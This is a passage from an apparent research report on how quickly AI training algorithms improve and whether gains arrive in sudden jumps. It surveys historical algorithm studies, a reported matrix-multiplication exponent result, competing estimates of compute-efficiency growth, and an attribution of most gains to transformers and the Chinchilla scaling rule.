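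Sherry and Thompson concluded that algorithms, unlike hardware, improve in large but infrequent steps. The average family of algorithms had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Their data show that large steps happen, but not that small ones are rare, because their definition of an improvement excludes most small steps. It would not count an algorithm that halved the work for every input, used less memory, or ran on many processors at once.

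### Smaller steps in practice

Measurements of working programs capture small improvements as well as large ones. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware had, and progress was fairly smooth when measured over periods of a few years.

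The most detailed data came from a competition in Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, two years apart. The best time for a problem fell by an average of 35% between competitions, or about 19% per year.

Problems varied widely around this average, with some taking almost as long as before and others a tiny fraction of the earlier time. The pace of improvement also changed, with times falling by 25% between 2007 and 2009 and by 59% between 2009 and 2011. At the earlier pace, the second fall would have taken about six years. The competition had changed its computers by 2011, though Grace thought this was probably not enough to explain the difference.

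Chess had a more obvious jump. On one long-running list, the best program gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength between 1985 and 2007. In 2008, after a program called Deep Rybka 3 took the lead, the top rating was four years ahead of the trend. But the list had moved to faster computers in the same update, which raised ratings by about 120 points on average, or 2.4 years of progress at the earlier rate. Part of the jump was real, since ratings also rose sharply on two other lists that kept the same hardware.

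Grace warned that people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast, and that easily measured abilities may improve faster than others. Her figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### Matrix multiplication: a leap on paper

Training a neural network consists mainly of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, so a faster way to multiply them might make AI easier to improve. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices that each have n rows and n columns.

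In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be divided into a two-by-two grid of blocks, and each block can be divided the same way, so the saving repeats at every level. The number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices then grows as n^2.81. The smallest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication.

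Progress after Strassen was slow. Quanta Magazine (2022) gave the record exponent as 2.37286, and by 2026 it had fallen only to 2.37118. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2, which is the lowest possible value because the answer alone contains n² numbers.

AI-generated work then sharply lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent within weeks. In late September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is below 2.258, and on October 2 it released one that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24 it released a proof that no method can do better, along with a version of the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that human researchers have since re-proved the October result in several ways.

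By AI Impacts' method, the size of this leap depends on which trend it is compared with. Between 1969 and 2026 the record fell by about 0.0077 a year on average, so the final drop of 0.121 equals about 16 years of progress. At the pace of the five years before the breakthrough, it equals about 360 years.

The nominal saving is also large. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, the counts are:

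| Method | Exponent | Operations | Saving over schoolbook method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1 trillion | 1× |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion | 6× |
| Best before September 2026 | 2.371 | 3.1 billion | 330× |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion | 1,000× |

The last step alone saves a factor of three. The savings beyond Strassen's are not available in practice, because the constant factors are so large. If a method needs K × n^2.25 operations, it uses fewer operations than the schoolbook method only when n is greater than K^(4/3). Nobody has published a practical value of K for the new method, but if it were a million, the method would use fewer operations only for matrices with more than 100 million rows and columns. Storing one matrix of that size would take 20 million gigabytes at two bytes per number. The matrices in language models usually have thousands or tens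 of thousands of rows.

The constants are large because of how the method works. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, built an explicit version from a technique that gets c + 2 results out of c multiplications of polynomials. Repeating it enough times gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this limit is 2.367, only slightly better than the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 only as c grows without bound. Pass called the algorithm "galactic", a term for methods whose constants are too large for practical use. The earlier record-holders have the same problem. Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of any record-setting method since 1990, though they found that such large constants were unusual among algorithms.

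Memory traffic is a separate obstacle. The theory counts only arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch numbers from memory, which can take longer than multiplying them. Fast methods also create many intermediate results that the chip has to store and fetch again. Programmers therefore get practical gains by other means. Kiss (2026), in *Write your own kernel optimiser*, describes rewriting programs by hand so that data flow suits the hardware. The programmer justine (2024) rewrote the multiplication routines of a program for running language models and reported that it read prompts 30% to 500% faster. The gain was greatest for short prompts, because the routines worked best on matrices small enough to fit in the processor's cache.

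A program can become faster while doing more arithmetic. Researchers at ETH Zurich multiplied large matrices up to 83 times as fast as the high-precision routine built into an NVIDIA B300 chip, according to GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026). Their method does dozens of multiplications for each one it replaces, but runs them on circuits designed for four-bit numbers. AI training already uses low-precision arithmetic, so this method could not speed it up by anything close to 83 times.

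The new exponent is therefore a leap in mathematics that leaves the cost of training AI unchanged, though it might still lead to a practical method. The proof of the lower limit also applies to matrices of a fixed size, and it shows that multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes at least 500 million multiplications. This doesn't rule out a saving of up to 2,000-fold over the schoolbook method, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can achieve most of it.

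### How far these rates apply to AI training

AI Impacts' figures are mainly evidence against enormous jumps. The study counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress, while this report counts one year as a jump in AI. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, ten years of algorithmic progress equals a saving of about 33,000-fold. A tenfold saving would be a major event in AI but would fall below AI Impacts' minimum. The study also left out AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, because it was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend, though that would be a jump by this report's definition.

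The frequency of leaps also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 leaps per trend in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in all other trends. Designers often care more about other things than these features. AI companies put most of their effort into general performance, so their overall progress should be smoother than these averages suggest, as Christiano would expect, although scores on a particular test could still leap.

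Sherry and Thompson's finding about problem size is the most relevant to AI, because training runs are enormous. The frequencies they report are harder to apply, because they studied algorithms that give exact answers, while training a neural network only approximates the best answer. The largest improvements in their data also replaced impractically slow methods, and today's training methods are not that slow.

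Grace's 2013 measurements are the closest match, because they compare how well working programs perform on real tasks. They suggest that steady gains with an occasional jump equal to a few years of progress are normal. But many of the programs came from individuals or small university groups, and AI companies now spend vastly more. The machine-learning data are also out of date. Grace reported steeply diminishing gains in accuracy in many areas of machine learning, just as deep learning was beginning to take over the field. AI Impacts later added a note that progress in machine learning had since become much faster.

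## How fast have machine-learning algorithms improved on average?

Most measurements since Grace's 2013 survey suggest that better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of roughly two to ten each year. Estimates are higher, at 16-fold a year or more, for how quickly models that use less compute match what a compute-intensive model has already achieved. These rates are a baseline for judging possible jumps.

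### Early measurements from image recognition

Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers from the years after AlexNet and measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy. By 2019 the best classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. In translation, they found that a transformer from 2017 matched a system from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months.

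Every number in this approach comes from a training run, and a sudden improvement would appear as a sharp drop in the compute needed from one year's best model to the next. However, the image-recognition figure covers a single task, at a level of accuracy that later methods reached easily. Hernandez and Brown also suggested that if efficiency only doubled every five years, people could fairly conclude that algorithmic progress had slowed.

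Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) used statistics instead of retraining, fitting a formula modelled on scaling laws to results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. Their 95% interval was 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16. According to the summary by Ho and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25% to 70% of the gains in accuracy to better algorithms, 30% to 55% to more compute and 10% to 30% to more data.

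### A scaling law that changes with time

Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models, mostly from published papers. For each one they needed the publication date, the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the loss on a standard collection of text, from either Wikipedia or the older Penn Treebank. They had enough information to use 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023.

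They started from the scaling law in the first section, which gives two models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of data the same loss, whatever year they come from. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues let both error terms shrink over time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

As in the original equation, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that no model can remove. Y is the model's publication date in years, and Y₀ is a reference year. The new constants a and b are the rates at which the error terms shrink when N and D stay the same.

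A later publication date therefore has the same effect on the loss as a larger model or more data. Ho and colleagues called these equivalent quantities effective parameters and effective data. Their doubling times, in years, are:

- for effective parameters, T_N = (α/a) × ln 2
- for effective data, T_D = (β/b) × ln 2

Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. The doubling time for effective compute, T_C, is therefore given by 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D, where T_N and T_D are the doubling times for effective parameters and effective data. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every T_C.

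The published estimates are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. With these values, effective parameters double about every 12 years and effective data about every nine months, so required compute halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data and reported a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The median corresponds to a 2.7-fold reduction in required compute per year, and the interval to reductions of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

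On these figures, almost all the progress came from making better use of data, but that split is unreliable. Higher estimates of a came with lower estimates of b, and neither was clearly different from zero. The combined rate was more stable. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Their preferred version omits E, which they could not estimate reliably from the data. Combining the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

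As a check, they also looked for later models that matched one of three well-known language models from 2019 to 2021 with less compute. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's level of performance, every 6.9 months for Gopher's and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's, so the estimate varied by a factor of 2.5 depending on the target model.

Extending the trend over the nine years to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain mentioned earlier. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to greater scale.

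These measurements are all indirect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares them to economists' estimates of productivity, which is the part of growth that measured inputs don't explain. Whatever the formula leaves out therefore counts as algorithmic progress. For example, newer models can use more of the preceding text to predict the next token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that the yearly drop in loss from this change was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress. They also couldn't tell whether a model needed less data because of a better algorithm or better-chosen text.

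### What an average rate hides

Ho and colleagues assumed that progress is a smooth exponential, so their method spreads any jump over the years around it. The table shows three made-up histories of compute savings. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the savings by ordinary least squares gives exactly the same rate for all three.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Fitted halving time |
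|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 1× | 2.8× | 8× | 23× | 64× | 8 months |
| An eightfold discovery every other year | 1× | 1× | 8× | 8× | 64× | 8 months |
| A single 32-fold discovery | 1× | 1× | 1× | 32× | 32× | 8 months |

The results in the lower two rows scatter further from the fitted line, so with perfect data one could tell the histories apart. Real results also scatter because companies differ in skill and researchers test their models in slightly different ways, which makes the histories harder to distinguish. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot reliably measure progress over short periods or the effect of a particular innovation.

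They did look for a change of pace by letting the rate of progress differ before and after the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but too little data to rule out a weaker one. This method tests for a lasting change in the rate. To measure a one-time gain, they had to decide in advance where to look, as they did when they added a separate term for the transformer.

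As with computer chips, improving algorithms may be getting harder even if the rate of progress is steady. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. If algorithmic progress had stayed at the same pace, and the new staff were as productive as the old, recalcitrance would also have risen about 2.3-fold a year.

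### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from post-training, which have become much more important since 2023. Newer estimates mostly use scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, and is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method.

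They then estimated how much extra compute raises capability by comparing models of different sizes from the same family. Suppose ten times the compute raises capability by half a point. If a model released a year later scores half a point higher than its predecessor with the same compute, a year of better methods had the same effect as ten times the compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the main result as sixfold progress a year, with intervals from twofold to 50-fold across model families. A different way of fitting the data gave 20-fold. The main analysis estimated the effect of extra compute from only 12 models in Meta's Llama families, and the result is very sensitive to that estimate.

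Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. They calculated how fast this length was growing and subtracted the growth due to compute. The remainder implied algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year (95% interval: 1.9-fold to 37-fold). This figure includes post-training but is close to the rate for pretraining alone.

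Prices are another source of evidence. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall came from competition, so the paper looked separately at open-weight models, which sell at prices closer to cost because anyone can download and run them. On the science test, the price of these models fell 4.6-fold a year, or 3.2-fold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware (90% interval: 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold). The rate on the mathematics test was almost the same.

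That threefold rate applies to the cost of using a model, not training it. A developer can train a small model on far more text than usual, which makes training less efficient but leaves a model that is cheap to run. The rate also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the open-weight models in their science data, they found no decline in price after adjusting for hardware.

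The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher compared models from 2023 to 2025 at a dozen levels of performance on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher plotted the least compute that any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60.

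The rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated an overall rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly progress | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for a fixed accuracy on images | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
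| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a fixed score on combined benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for tasks of a fixed length | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running open models, adjusted for hardware, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
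| Scher | Least training compute for a score already reached, 2023–2025 | 16× to 57× | 2× to 200× around a best guess of 20× |

The pretraining rate is the right one for converting a pretraining discovery into years of progress. Even a tenfold saving would not count as a jump if it were measured against the 16-fold rate for catching up.

### Catching up with an existing model

Matching the best existing model with less compute is different from building a better one. Suppose a company trains the world's best model with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later a competitor matches it with 5 × 10^24, a 20-fold reduction. The competitor still might not be able to spend 10^26 FLOP and get a model as good as the old methods would have produced with 20 times that amount. It may have found savings that work only for smaller models, or learned from the first company's results.

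*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found both slow and fast progress in a single dataset of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of compute from three other influences: improvements that all developers shared, lasting differences between developers, and peculiarities of individual models.

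Shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period. The midpoints of those parts are about 20 months apart, so the reduction was roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the least compute any major developer used to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

The gap exists because models released at about the same time differ widely in efficiency. The most efficient major developer got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer. Even within the same company, some models could be more than 40 times as efficient as others. Scher's method picks the model that used the least compute at each level of performance, so it tracks the most efficient models. As companies release more models, the least compute used at each level is likely to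 fall even if typical methods stay the same.

The first model to reach a level can also distort the estimated rate. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in Scher's data to reach a score of 45, and it used a lot of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less, but the field's methods had not improved by that much in a week.

A commenter argued that Grok 3 and one of Meta's models, both widely considered inefficient, were responsible for the high overall estimate. Scher repeated the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter still thought the estimate was too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and newer models use more compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Scher and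 the commenter agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catching up.

Mertens and colleagues attributed 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold between the best model at the start of their data and the best at the end. This suggests that falling costs for existing abilities are weak evidence of a sudden advance in what the best models can do.

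### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation makes catching up even faster. A developer uses a strong model, the teacher, to produce answers or other training signals, and trains a smaller model, the student, on them. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of BERT's training compute.

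When a student model is distilled from a teacher, researchers usually count only the compute used to train the student. A student that matches its teacher with 3% of the compute then looks like a 33-fold improvement in efficiency, even though training it required training the teacher first. Distillation alone also doesn't produce a model better than the teacher.

Whether to count this saving depends on the question. Scher included distilled models because anyone who wants to match an existing system can learn from it, and the cost of matching it determines how fast its abilities spread. Ho, Denain and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because they wanted to know how a model's capability depends on the compute in its own final training run. Their choice is better for judging whether AI has become easier to improve, but it is hard to apply because developers often don't disclose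 whether they used distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues' results changed little when they included the models they had identified as distilled.

### Disputes over the estimates

Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out a more basic problem with Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula. The formula uses a model's date to stand for the quality of its methods, as if all developers had equally good methods at any one time. If developers with better methods also tend to use either more or less data than their rivals in the same year, the formula mixes the effect of the methods with the effect of the data.

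The 2024 paper's fitted value of β, which describes how much extra data helps, was only about 0.04. Experiments that keep the method fixed suggest that data helps far more. If so, each year's improvement in loss is worth much less extra data than the paper's formula implies. Whitfill's first rough estimate was that the estimated rate of progress could be nine times too high, which would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, later called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

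Most of the models in the 2024 paper used amounts of compute for which different scaling laws predict similar slopes, so the low value of β may also have arisen because the data were insufficient to distinguish it from a higher one. In that case, the nine-fold correction would be too large, but the original estimate would also be uncertain.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argued that three well-known figures for algorithmic progress describe different things and agree mostly by coincidence. Ho and colleagues reported a halving time of eight months for pretraining. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that progress was about fourfold a year, which is a halving time of six months. Gundlach and colleagues reported that running costs fell threefold a year, which is a halving time of about seven and a half months.

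Byrnes attributed much of the first figure to a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale, which the next section discusses. He thought distillation explained most of the fall in running costs. One reader objected that distillation should give a single gain when developers first adopt it, not a continuing trend. Byrnes replied that teacher models keep improving, so students of the same size distilled from them keep improving too. The reader accepted that this could produce a steady decline in cost.

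Amodei's figure of fourfold progress a year seemed far too high to Byrnes. Over seven years it would amount to a 16,000-fold gain, and he suspected that Amodei had counted some improvements twice. Another reader pointed out that Amodei was describing the current pace, not the whole period. Byrnes accepted the correction but doubted that progress had been much slower around 2020, when there were presumably more easy improvements left to find.

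Byrnes also tested his account against nanochat, a small language model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built to match GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later. The cost fell about 600-fold, or by half every nine months. Part of the saving came from cheaper hardware rather than better algorithms. Another part probably came from the training text, since GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit and nanochat on carefully selected educational material.

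In the most detailed reply to Byrnes, a critic listed many innovations in recent Chinese models that his low estimate for improvements to the core learning algorithm had left out. One was Muon, an optimizer that by itself saves about half the compute. Byrnes had based the estimate on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tested only a handful of innovations. Hans Gundlach, the study's lead author, answered that it was meant to explain progress up to 2023 and that the innovations the critic listed were outside its scope. The low estimate may therefore be reasonable for the period up to 2023 but too low for the years since.

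The same critic noted that Gopher, a 2021 model, reached the same score on a common-sense test as two 2023 model families with about a tenth of the compute. The critic took this as evidence of large algorithmic gains, but Byrnes thought better data was a more likely explanation. Either way, the older model was more efficient, which supports Whitfill's point that a model's date is a poor guide to the quality of its methods.

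Narrower definitions give slower rates. Gundlach estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that progress is about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held constant. In October 2026, Tadepalli combined four estimates, giving half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' figure for running costs, and got 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. One of the four was about 9% a year because it excluded every gain that grows with scale.

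## How much of the gain came from a few large innovations?

To tell whether a few large innovations produced most of the gain, researchers have to divide the total among specific changes in method. The most thorough attempt, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, covers 2012 to 2023, the same years as Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000-fold gain. It attributes most of the gain it could explain to two changes, both of which save more compute as training runs grow.

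### Undoing improvements one at a time

The researchers began with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range | 1.87× |
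| The optimizer AdamW instead of the simpler SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters after each batch of text | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Gives the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Applies a nonlinear function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how large the adjustments are at each stage of training | under 1.05× |

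None of these changes doubled efficiency. If efficiency doubles every eight months, even the largest change equals about seven months of progress, so none would count as a jump.

The gains also overlap, so tests that remove one part at a time tend to overstate what each part contributed. When the researchers undid four of the changes together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate results predicts 3.55 times. They compared this to putting the engine of a Model T, an early Ford, into a modern car. The engine might perform far worse there than it did in the original car, which would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

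Before 2017, the leading language models used an older design, the LSTM. All the tested innovations together, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates for them from other work. These were a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network, a threefold gain from better training text, and a gain of about 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total was still only about 76-fold, and Ho and colleagues' estimate was 290 times as large.

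### How a gain can grow with compute

The gap could close if some innovations save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Take the part of the loss that training can remove, and suppose that it falls with compute C as follows:

- with the old method, a₁C^(−α₁)
- with the new method, a₂C^(−α₂)

The constants a₁ and a₂ set the level of each curve, and the exponents α₁ and α₂ set how steeply it falls. If a developer trains a model using the new method and compute C, the old method needs some other amount, C′, to reach the same loss:

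a₁C′^(−α₁) = a₂C^(−α₂)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C′/C = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and it grows with compute if the new method has the larger exponent. For example, if α₂ is 1.2 times α₁, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by about four.

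The table shows a hypothetical method that has this ratio of exponents and gives a 1.5-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP. The last column assumes an eight-month halving time.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the old method | Years of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| 10^21 | 6× | 1.7 |
| 10^24 | 24× | 3.0 |
| 10^27 | 95× | 4.4 |

A researcher who tests this method at 10^18 FLOP sees a modest saving of one third. Only tests at several scales would show the steeper curve. A method could even do worse than the old one in small experiments and better in large ones, so a laboratory that tested only small models would discard it.

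Whether such a gain is sudden depends on when developers find the method. If they adopt it at 10^18 FLOP, the gain grows gradually as they train larger models over many years. If they find it only once they are training with 10^24 FLOP, they get the whole 24-fold gain at once. A late discovery causes a larger jump, much like Bostrom's last missing piece, except that here the growth comes from compute instead of from the other parts of the system.

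But a late discovery also becomes less likely as compute grows, because the larger advantage of a neglected method like the transformer makes it easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a very poor version would then beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, rather than 1,000-fold, so researchers could hardly miss it.

### From LSTMs to transformers

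An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a passage one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Details from early in a long passage can disappear from the summary before they become relevant. A transformer keeps every token available and, for each prediction, calculates how much weight to give each earlier token. It can also process all the tokens of a training passage at the same time, which suits modern chips.

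To compare how the two designs scale, the researchers trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, a ratio of about 1.39. By the formula above, each thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 15.

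The transformer's advantage grew even within the small range of sizes the researchers tested. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the removable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. On the fitted curves, going from the higher target to the lower one multiplied the compute needed by about 27 for a transformer and about 100 for an LSTM.

The smaller innovations moved the curve down but made almost no difference to the exponent, which measures how steep the curve is. A transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, and the choice between AdamW and SGD had little effect on it.

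Extending the curves to the compute in use in 2017 gives the transformer a gain of about 77-fold. Perhaps a third of a doubling of that came from later improvements to the transformer, so the original design would still have been worth about four years of progress at an eight-month halving time. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's value lower, at nearly two years. On either figure, the gain was large enough to count as a jump if developers adopted the transformer within months. This fits what Ho and colleagues found when they looked for a change of pace, since 2017 was the only cutoff with a pronounced difference.

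For 2023, when a notable model took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, the same extrapolation gives a gain of roughly 1,300 times for a transformer with a well-chosen balance of parameters and text. Developers got most of the increase since 2017 by training larger transformers, which needed no further discovery about architecture.

### From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and text at about the same rate. Their rule is known as Chinchilla, after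 the model they trained with it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* includes formulas for both rules and for the loss that results. Working through them gives these figures, where B stands for billion:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's balance | Chinchilla's balance | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4B parameters, 12B tokens | 0.6B parameters, 26B tokens | 1.2× |
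| 10^22 | 41B parameters, 40B tokens | 5.2B parameters, 320B tokens | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 1,200B parameters, 140B tokens | 41B parameters, 4,000B tokens | 18× |

At 10^20 FLOP, choosing between Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla rule makes little difference. As compute rises, Kaplan's rule produces ever larger models trained on too little text, which wastes more and more compute. Adopting the Chinchilla rule only meant choosing a different model size and amount of text before training, with no new kind of network or optimizer.

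Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small models used in the experiments. They also found that Kaplan's team had left some parameters out of the count and had used the same warm-up period, the opening phase of training, for every model. These mistakes did little harm in the experiments but wasted a lot of compute when developers applied the rule to much larger models.

The actual gain may have been smaller than the table suggests. Developers who already trained on more text than Kaplan recommended had less to gain from the new rule, and nobody knows how closely most developers followed Kaplan's advice.

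### Adding up the pieces

The shares of the total gain below are for the compute levels of 2023. Because gains multiply, each share is calculated from the logarithm of the gain, so a tenfold gain counts twice as much as a 3.2-fold gain.

| Change | Gain | Share of the explained total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
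| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total is about 2.1-fold progress a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold. The remaining 6.5-fold difference could come from better text, better tokenizers and many small innovations that nobody tested. It could also come from errors in either estimate.

The 352-fold figure is the weakest part of this calculation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments would have needed roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers extrapolated their curves by a factor of more than 50,000. Over that range, a small error in the exponents has a very large effect. When the researchers raised or lowered the gap between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

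The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but published very little on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might give LSTMs a steeper curve. Even so, the two large changes supplied most of the explained gain in every version of the calculation in the study. The size of the total gain is therefore much less certain than the finding that most of it came from a few changes.

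Mixture of experts might belong with these two innovations. Its twofold gain assumes that the saving is the same at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. The gain is sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP in the other. These estimates differ widely, but on either one, the figure in the last row of the table is too small.

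For small training runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, while Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, would have brought about a 32-fold gain. The decade's thousandfold gains went to developers who could afford large training runs.

### The baseline changes the answer

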